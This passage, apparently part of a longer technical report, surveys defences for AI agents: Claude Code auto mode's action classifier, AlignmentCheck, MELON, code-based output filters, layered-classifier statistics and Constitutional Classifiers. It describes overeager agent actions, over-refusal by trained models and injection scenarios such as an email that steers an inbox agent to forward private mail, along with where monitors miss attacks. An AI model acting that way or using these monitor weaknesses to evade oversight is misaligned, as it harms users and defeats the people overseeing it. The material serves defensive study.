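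Working out what the user wanted is the harder part, because the same forwarding action can be theft in one session and routine in another. The main designs differ in the information they use to decide.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the developer to approve most commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reports that developers approved 93% of these requests. People who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading what they approve, and some developers had turned the requests off. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions.

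Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it found. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy. A prompt injection may have hijacked it. The model may also be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic does not currently see in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two because it had real examples of them, but blocking the action helps in all four cases.

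A proposed tool call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the call with a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and with the developer's own rules. A call that these permit runs at once. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
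2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the developer can review them through version control.
3. Most other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In the first stage, the classifier generates a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the classifier runs again on the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before giving a verdict.
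5. If the second stage also flags the call, Claude Code refuses to run it. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
6. If the call runs, a separate probe scans the result before it enters the agent's context window. When the text resembles an injection, the probe adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request.

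The server can reuse most of its first-stage computation in the second stage. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the developer what to do. In a run with no developer present, the March version ended the process at that point. Anthropic's current documentation says that the agent instead keeps working, but the refused action does not run. This gives a hijacked agent more chances to find a call that passes.

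The classifier works from a long prompt with more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or switching off logging. Under this prompt, it has to judge an action by what it does, not by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier has to evaluate the script. The prompt also sets a high standard for consent. A request to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. According to the documentation, telling the agent that it may "force-push", or overwrite a branch's shared history, does not lift the block either unless the developer names the branch.

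Agents sometimes delegate part of a job to another agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does may seem authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts. It checks again when that agent finishes, in case something the agent read hijacked it. If the second check flags a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the agent's report but does not withhold the report.

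### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the tool results, which makes the classifier hard to manipulate with an injection. It also removes everything the agent wrote about its own actions, because a hijacked or overeager agent may write that the user has already approved an action, and the classifier might accept this.

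Suppose an email assistant used the same design. The probe scans the twelve messages and may add a warning about the last one. If the agent follows the hidden sentence anyway, it proposes to forward a month of internal mail to an outside address. The classifier receives that proposed call and the user's request to summarise today's inbox. It can't see the twelfth email, but it doesn't need to, because the request doesn't call for sending mail to anyone.

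This design is weak against a more careful attack. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the accountant, and an injected email supplies a false address for the accountant. The classifier receives only the user's request and the call that sends the invoice, so it cannot determine whether the address came from the user's contacts or from a stranger's email. A strict classifier could refuse every address the user had not typed, but it would also refuse the accountant's real address. Anthropic describes the same gap with a job number that the user never mentioned, and accepts it as a tradeoff for resisting injections.

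Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, most of it from sources an attacker cannot easily write to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by adding information about the classifier's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then ran a second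 set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The classifier now also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that developers keep with a project. The file helps the classifier recognise what the developer has authorised. But it may also expose the classifier to hostile text again in a limited way, since anyone who can edit the file can write something the classifier will read.

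### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March, each measured on different data.

| Test data | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

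The second stage cut false alarms by about 95%, from roughly 850 in 10,000 calls to 40. In both sets of dangerous actions, it also caused more than half of the misses by clearing actions that the first stage had flagged.

The 17% figure is the most realistic of the three, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It is also the least precise. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

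None of these tests used an agent that an injection had hijacked. The synthetic thefts come closest, because they include sending private data to outside servers and hiding passwords in web addresses, often in disguised form. They don't show how often an injection would get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that appears to be authorised. (An outside test of auto mode against injections, in which no attack succeeded, measured the model and both layers together.)

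Auto mode became generally available in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and from 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions. Anthropic justified the change partly by comparing the classifier with human approval, which it replaces. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

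The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have blocked almost nothing more. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful review when the stakes are high.

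The March error rates may no longer describe the product. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default when Claude Code sends the review request itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests. The rules have also changed, and the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A developer who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This rule makes false evidence of consent less useful to an attacker, but it would also prevent an email assistant from running the legitimate errand.

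### AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning

LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of guards that includes Prompt Guard 2, also has an output classifier called *AlignmentCheck*. It uses a second language model that receives the whole record of the agent's run, including the agent's reasoning. Guided by a few worked examples in its prompt, this model compares the agent's behaviour with the user's stated objective and looks for contradictions and signs that the agent has changed its goal.

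Reading the agent's reasoning can reveal a hijacking sooner. In the inbox example, the agent might write, after receiving the twelve messages, that it must first forward last month's mail. AlignmentCheck could flag the run then. Auto mode's classifier would have to wait for a suspicious tool call, and the first call might only search the mailbox, which looks harmless. The fuller record could also help with the invoice, because it may show that the accountant's address came from a stranger's email.

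The same record exposes the auditing model to the attacker's text. An injection can argue that forwarding the mail would help the user. If the agent accepts and repeats that argument, the auditing model reads it twice, once in the email and once in the agent's own words. A developer also needs access to the agent's reasoning, but some commercial models return only a summary of it.

Little evidence on AlignmentCheck has been published. DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that, with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the auditor, it detected 83% of attacks in private test data, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Chennabasappa and colleagues reported better results against indirect injections than earlier methods, but called AlignmentCheck experimental. Its 17% miss rate is the same as auto mode's on overeager actions, but the two figures come from unrelated tests, so they don't show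 which method is better.

Anthropic found that a longer record made its classifier worse, which is evidence against Meta's choice but not conclusive. Anthropic measured the effect on overeager actions, where the main danger is that the agent makes its own mistake sound reasonable. With injections, the extra text may contain both the attacker's argument and proof of the attack. Whether that text helps or hurts the auditing model probably depends on how well the model itself resists injection.

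Each kind of check can also catch problems the other misses. Anthropic points out that a harmful action can expose a model that conceals its reasons, and that a model's reasoning may reveal its intention even when its actions look harmless. A developer could run a classifier that reads only actions and an auditor that reads everything, and block a call if either flags it. The developer would have to pay for both checks and accept the false alarms of both.

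### MELON reruns the agent without the user's request

Zhu and colleagues avoid asking any model for a verdict. Their method, MELON, relies on a difference between normal and hijacked behaviour. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. If an injection has taken over, the action depends mainly on the injected text, so the agent would do much the same thing whatever the user had asked. In symbols, with T for the user's task and O for the tool results, a successful attack means that

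P(next action | T, earlier actions, O) ≈ P(next action | O).

MELON tests for this by running the agent's model twice at each step:

1. The model generates its next tool call as usual, from the user's request, its earlier actions and the tool results.
2. The software also runs the model on the tool results alone. In place of the user's request, it supplies a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
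3. The software stores any tool calls from this masked run without executing them.
4. It compares each call from the normal run with all the stored calls. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call takes effect.

With a clean inbox, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls. With the twelfth email present, it may call a tool to search for internal messages or forward them to the outsider. If the normal run proposes the same call, the software stops it. If the agent ignores the hidden sentence and writes a summary, there is no match, and the user gets the summary.

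The comparison has to tolerate small differences, such as a changed subject line. The software therefore turns each call into a short description, and an embedding model converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are the lists for two calls, their similarity is

sim = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. MELON flags the pair if the similarity exceeds 0.8. For sending email, it compares only the recipients, because the two runs may word the message differently.

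Storing the calls from earlier steps matters because the two runs may make the attacker's call at different steps. The normal run may finish part of the user's task first, while the masked run has no other task and starts on the attacker's immediately. Comparing only the tool calls matters more. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the model's accompanying text, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

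The table shows their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The two attack measures are averages over four fixed attacks. The last column shows the results with prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request) added.

| Measure | No defence | MELON | MELON with sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks completed | 80.4% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 69.1% | 58.8% | 68.7% |
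| Attack success rate | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

MELON nearly eliminated these attacks, but on its own it also stopped legitimate work. It raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 clean tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are a security risk and that MELON was right to stop them. But it still fails a user who wants the agent to work through a list of tasks from a colleague's email, because the masked run produces the same actions as the normal one and MELON cannot detect that the user delegated the decision to the colleague. The number of completed tasks fell from 78 to 66, and the nine false alarms cannot explain the whole drop.

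A larger weakness of MELON is that it misses attacks that need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed across three models. In 48 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer, such as advice to buy something expensive. If the hidden sentence in the inbox told the agent to recommend a fraudulent supplier in its summary, MELON would have no tool calls to compare. In ten other cases, the tool results already contained information that the attack needed. The normal run used that information while the masked run fetched it again, so their calls did not match.

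The paper offers a mathematical guarantee for an extended version of MELON with n masked runs, each with a different neutral instruction. This version averages the n similarity scores and flags the action if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If hijacked actions have an expected score μ above θ, then

probability of a miss ≤ e^(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, the limit is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. But the inequality behind this formula requires the runs to err independently, and they all use the same model on the same attack text, so an injection that confuses one run may well confuse the others. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks through the answer, because the assumption about μ fails when there is no tool call to match. The ordinary version already roughly doubles the number of model calls, so 100 masked runs would rarely be practical. The ordinary version's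 two runs can take place at the same time, which limits the delay.

### Plain-code checks on answers

Some output checks use no language model. LlamaFirewall includes a scanner that uses regular expressions to find things like passwords in an agent's output, and another that checks the code an agent writes against fixed rules for known security flaws. These scanners don't follow instructions in the text they check, and they apply the same rules even when an attacker has manipulated the agent's model.

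*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested this advantage with more than 20,000 attacks. The target was a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including a login token. The attacker was a second system built on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of up to 500 rounds, it sent ten messages and used the answers to revise its most successful attempts. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret the answer contained and less for the chatbot's assigned name or phrases copied from the system prompt.

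They compared nine configurations. The output filter was a piece of code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt.

| Defence | First round with a score of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | Within 10 |
| Rules and a model that screen the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Priority labels for the system prompt and the user's message | 247 |
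| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these together | Never |
| All of these except the output filter | Never; highest score 0.10 |

Only the two configurations with the output filter never leaked anything. Deep and colleagues ran each of them three more times for 500 rounds and again found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the figure may be for each configuration. Short tests can also be misleading. After 25 rounds, the defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt had a highest score of only 0.05, but it later leaked all three secrets.

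Deep and colleagues conclude that only code outside the model can enforce a security boundary, but their last configuration complicates this. It combined the defences without the output filter and leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. A score of 0.10 is too low to include any of the secrets, so every leak consisted of minor details. The layers that rely on a model had each failed alone, but together they protected the secrets, at least in this one run.

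The output filter's perfect record is also partly due to the scoring. Both the filter and the scoring program looked for text from the system prompt, so an answer that gave away a secret in reworded or encoded form would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. The experiment shows that an attacker cannot make a string comparison ignore a match, but it doesn't show that no secret got out. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

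The result carries over well to other cases where the developer can list the exact strings that must never leave, such as passwords and access keys, but poorly to most harmful actions. The private messages in the inbox are not on any list, and a useful summary has to repeat parts of them. In the experiment, the attacker read the answer, so the secret was forbidden wherever it appeared, whereas in the inbox example the reader is the owner of the mail. Forwarding the messages is harmful because of where they go and because the user never asked for it, and a search for forbidden text checks neither the destination nor the user's request.

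Code can at least check the destination by comparing every recipient with a list of approved addresses. This would stop the theft however the attacker had worded the email, but it would also stop the user from forwarding a message to a new client. Such a rule is a limit on the agent's permissions, since it applies equally to actions the user wants.

Code can also make the final answer safer. An injection might lead the agent to add a remote image to its summary, with private text hidden in the image's web address. When the user's mail program loaded the image, it would send that text to the attacker's server. A filter can remove every image and link that points to an unapproved site, without judging why the agent included it. But it cannot catch a summary that leaves out an important email or recommends a fraudulent supplier, because the wording may be ordinary. A checker would have to compare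 the summary with the twelve messages to detect this, which would expose the checker to the attacker's text as well.

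## Running input and output classifiers together: thresholds, false alarms and cost

A developer can run an input classifier and an output classifier on the same agent and stop the agent if either one raises an alarm. An attack then has to get past both. The benefit depends on how many attacks the second classifier catches that the first one misses, and the second classifier also adds false alarms and computation.

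### When two classifiers miss the same attacks

Suppose each classifier misses 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the attacks that got past the first, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the same rule for any number of independent layers, multiplying their miss rates. But if both classifiers miss the same attacks, 20% still get through.

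Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. If both classifiers miss a share m of attacks, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then

share that passes both = m² + φ · m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, 12% of attacks pass both, three times as many as independence would predict.

Two classifiers can miss the same attacks because they share training data or a definition of what to look for. A second classifier that, like Prompt Guard 2, looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions would miss the same plainly worded requests. Misses also overlap because some attacks are hard for any classifier to detect. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and each classifier misses 5% of them, while 20% are subtle and each misses 80% of those. Each classifier then misses 20% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each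 group, 13% of all attacks pass both classifiers, and nearly all of these are subtle.

An input classifier and an output classifier should miss fewer of the same attacks than two text classifiers would, because one checks the incoming text and the other checks the agent's action. The false invoice address described earlier could still get past both, because the email looks like ordinary business correspondence and the user did ask the agent to send an invoice to the accountant.

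*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) measured the overlap between safeguards against jailbreaks. The highest correlation, 0.646, was between two probes trained on the same data that read different layers of the same network. At that correlation, two classifiers that each miss 20% of attacks would both miss 14%. But the correlation was only 0.026 above the study's null value, so the probes' shared design may explain little of it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examined rule-based and language-model checks on agents' actions, and also could not separate the effect of shared mechanisms from that of hard cases. The distinction matters to developers because switching to a different kind of classifier can remove a shared flaw but may not help with attacks that every kind finds hard to detect.

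Other results support mixing different kinds of detector. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that several injection detectors made many of their errors on the same category of disguised attacks, but not on exactly the same examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared a probe on the guarded model's hidden states with separate classifier models. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers.

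The agent's own model acts as another layer of defense. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks missed by two production detectors were about as likely to succeed against the model as those the detectors caught, with success rates of 39% to 44% and 37% to 46% respectively. A detector that catches half of such attacks should therefore prevent about half of the successful ones.

### False alarms add up too

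Stopping the agent when either classifier flags an item lets fewer attacks through, but a false alarm from either one also stops the agent. The table assumes that each classifier misses 20% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 20% | 1% |
| Two classifiers; stop if either flags | 4% | 2% |
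| Two classifiers; stop only if both flag | 36% | 0.01% |
| Three classifiers; stop if at least two flag | 10% | 0.03% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote among three classifiers beats a single one on both measures, though correlated errors would reduce the advantage. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, includes majority voting as one way to combine detectors.

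The number of false alarms an extra layer adds can depend on the test set. Munirathinam added a detector that compares text with known attacks, allowing for substituted words. On one public collection, it raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 and added no false alarms among 56 harmless texts. On 339 harmless texts containing words common in attacks, it raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

### Why most alarms can be false

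Injections are rare in most agents' inputs, so even a classifier with a low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an organisation's agents receive 1,000,000 tool results, 0.1% of which contain an injection. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and has a false positive rate of 0.5% would raise 900 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

| Tool results | Flagged | Passed | Total |
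|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 alarms, about 15%, are real. If π is the share of results that are injected, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that, because attacks are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters more than its balance of errors on a test set with many attacks.

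Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier whose F1 on held-out data was above 0.98, and in *PIDS-Bench* they calculated what share of its alarms would be real at different rates of injection. The share would be 89% if one input in ten were an injection, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were. People who review such alarms may learn to dismiss them, much as developers came to approve nearly every request from Claude Code.

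False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent reads 50 harmless results and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 22%.

If every alarm stops the agent, more than a fifth of these tasks will stop for no reason.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms with real detectors. He replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks without any injections, so every alarm was false. AgentDojo supplied 339 tool results from 97 tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533 from 675. He counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its results.

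| Detector | AgentDojo: results flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: results flagged | τ-bench: tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

These tasks are short, averaging 3.5 results each in AgentDojo. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.6% would stop about 26% of tasks with 50 results. A detector that flags none of 1,533 results could still have a false positive rate of around 0.2%, which would stop about 9% of tasks of that length.

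Tests on ordinary prose would not have predicted these failures. Protect AI's classifier flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a tool result that confirmed a password change. The format of tool results seems to be part of the problem. In another AgentDojo test, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its detection rate. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results.

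### Moving the threshold

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The table shows three settings of an imaginary classifier, again with one injection per 1,000 tool results.

| Threshold | Injections caught | False positive rate | Alarms that are real | 50-result tasks wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 2% | 92% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.5% | 15% | 22% |
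| High | 70% | 0.05% | 58% | 2% |

Some detectors have no threshold that catches most attacks while raising few false alarms. At the usual threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of AgentDojo's injections in Liu's test but flagged 20% of harmless tool results. When he raised the threshold to cut false positives to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of injections, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 still caught 69.4% at that rate. PIGuard scores many harmless tool results as high as attacks, so no threshold can separate them.

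The best setting depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that an item is an injection, C the expected damage from letting an injection through and c the cost of stopping the agent wrongly, then stopping is worthwhile when

p · C > (1 − p) · c.

If an injection would cause $1,000 of damage (C) and a false alarm costs $1 (c), the agent should stop whenever the probability of an injection (p) exceeds about 0.1%. Stopping at every alarm would then be worthwhile even if only 15 in 100 were real. But if the agent's model follows only one injection in 1,000, the expected damage falls to $1, and stopping is worthwhile only when p exceeds 50%. A more resistant model therefore justifies a higher threshold.

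A classifier's score can overstate the probability that a text is an attack. About a fifth of PIGuard's training texts were injections, a far larger share than in an ordinary inbox, so a score of 0.5 on an email may correspond to a much smaller chance of a real attack.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure how often trigger words such as "ignore" cause false alarms. They compared word frequencies in injections and ordinary text, removed irrelevant words with the help of a language model and three reviewers, and kept 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three of these words.

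| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| PIGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The false positive rate of Protect AI's classifier tripled on harmless sentences with trigger words, while PIGuard's did not rise. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety classifier, flagged one of the 339 sentences but caught only 28% of attacks.

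PIGuard had trained on similar sentences, which can make test results misleading, as Shire and Kim showed. They tested a DeBERTa classifier on 600 harmless prompts about security that they had written and 872 harmless prompts on related topics from public collections. It flagged 48% of the first group and 31% of the second. After they added 419 harmless examples resembling the first group to its training data, it flagged 0.1% of that group but still flagged 31% of the public prompts. PIGuard's many false alarms on AgentDojo suggest that its improvement also did not carry over to unfamiliar text.

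Adjusting the threshold would not have solved the problem. Before the extra training, nearly a third of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9. Among settings that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, but an agent that handles security reports or documentation about AI may receive many like them.

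### Which surface cues defences learn

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tried to isolate the cues behind such errors. They used only harmless prompts and looked for three biases, related to a text's position, trigger words and topic. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign for all three biases, and five guard classifiers for the trigger-word bias.

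The position test put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. With questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of first questions and 4% of second ones. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. Both methods teach a model to ignore an instruction that appears after the genuine one, and these models seem to have learned to reject whatever comes later. A user who makes two requests in one message could have the second one refused.

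The clearest evidence about the guard classifiers comes from Li and colleagues, who tested the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each, both with those words and with them removed.

| Guard classifier | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
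| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's few false alarms and more than half of Protect AI's. They hardly matter for Deepset's classifier, which flags most of the sentences with or without them. Lakera Guard's figures are hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's. In their test it flagged about 42 of the 339 sentences. Even if all of those were in this subset, they would make up only 37% of it. Lakera may have changed the service between the two tests, or the teams may have used different settings.

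The evidence for a topic bias is weaker. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. The researchers attribute these drops to topics missing from the training data. But five of the six averages they report for the two models match the results for paired questions, where most of the loss was on the second question. On MMLU questions that came first in a pair, Llama 3's accuracy fell only from 68% to 60% with StruQ and to 55% with SecAlign. Unfamiliar topics may still do some harm, but this comparison does not separate their effect from the effect of position.

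### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented system that pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. It is designed to stop users from jailbreaking a model to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because it does not target prompt injection, its success rates cannot be applied to injected emails, but its developers faced the same choices about thresholds, false alarms and cost.

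Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained the pair:

1. They write a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes questions and answers in both categories.
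3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known types of jailbreak. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless material from other sources and use the whole collection to fine-tune two language models as classifiers.

If the threat changes, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new training data. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because they are used to train the classifiers to allow acceptable requests that resemble forbidden ones.

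The input classifier checks the whole prompt to determine whether to block it. Its training includes prompts that request coded answers, to cover a weakness of the output classifier, which checks only the output and could miss such answers.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token of the answer. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software stops the answer there, so the user does not have to wait for a check of the finished text. Its training minimises

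loss = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first t tokens)).

The sum runs over every position t in the answer, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not. BCE is the cross-entropy loss used for ordinary classifiers. L_next, weighted by λ, is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model.

The software ends an answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold, even if later scores would have been low. With a threshold of 0.6 and successive scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it stops at the second token. To reflect this, training gradually replaces the current score in the loss with the highest score so far, which in this example is 0.1, then 0.7, then 0.7 again. Training therefore penalises a brief false alarm in a harmless answer throughout the rest of that answer.

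The researchers chose the two thresholds together, trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within set limits on false alarms. If they had tuned each classifier separately to those limits, the two together could have raised up to twice as many false alarms as allowed.

An early version, built without a strict limit on false alarms, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. It also withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks by outside testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on all ten target questions. One apparent success came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

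A revised version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was far more practical. Sharma and colleagues report that the success rate of new jailbreaks in automated tests fell from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions, a difference that an average over all traffic mostly hides.

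The researchers also tested the early version's layers on a sample of the testers' prompts. Without classifiers, 14% of the prompts succeeded. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded with the input classifier alone. These figures don't show whether the two classifiers missed attacks independently. Determining that would require the output classifier's miss rate on all the attacks, including those the input classifier stopped.

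### Escalating only the suspicious cases

Further testing showed that classifiers judging the input and output separately could miss attacks, because each half could look innocent by itself. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model answer in language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more computation than the pair.

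To reduce the cost, the researchers arranged two classifiers as a cascade. A small one checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the first finds suspicious. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one check by each classifier and e is the share of exchanges that the first escalates, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large one every time. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A more efficient large classifier accounted for a threefold reduction, so the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of just under two.

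The final version uses a linear probe on the guarded model's hidden states as the first stage. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines the outputs of both stages before conversion to probabilities (z):

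z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The system ran in the background during that month, so its verdicts did not affect users. The table gives computation relative to the older pair of classifiers. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
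|---|---|---|---|---|
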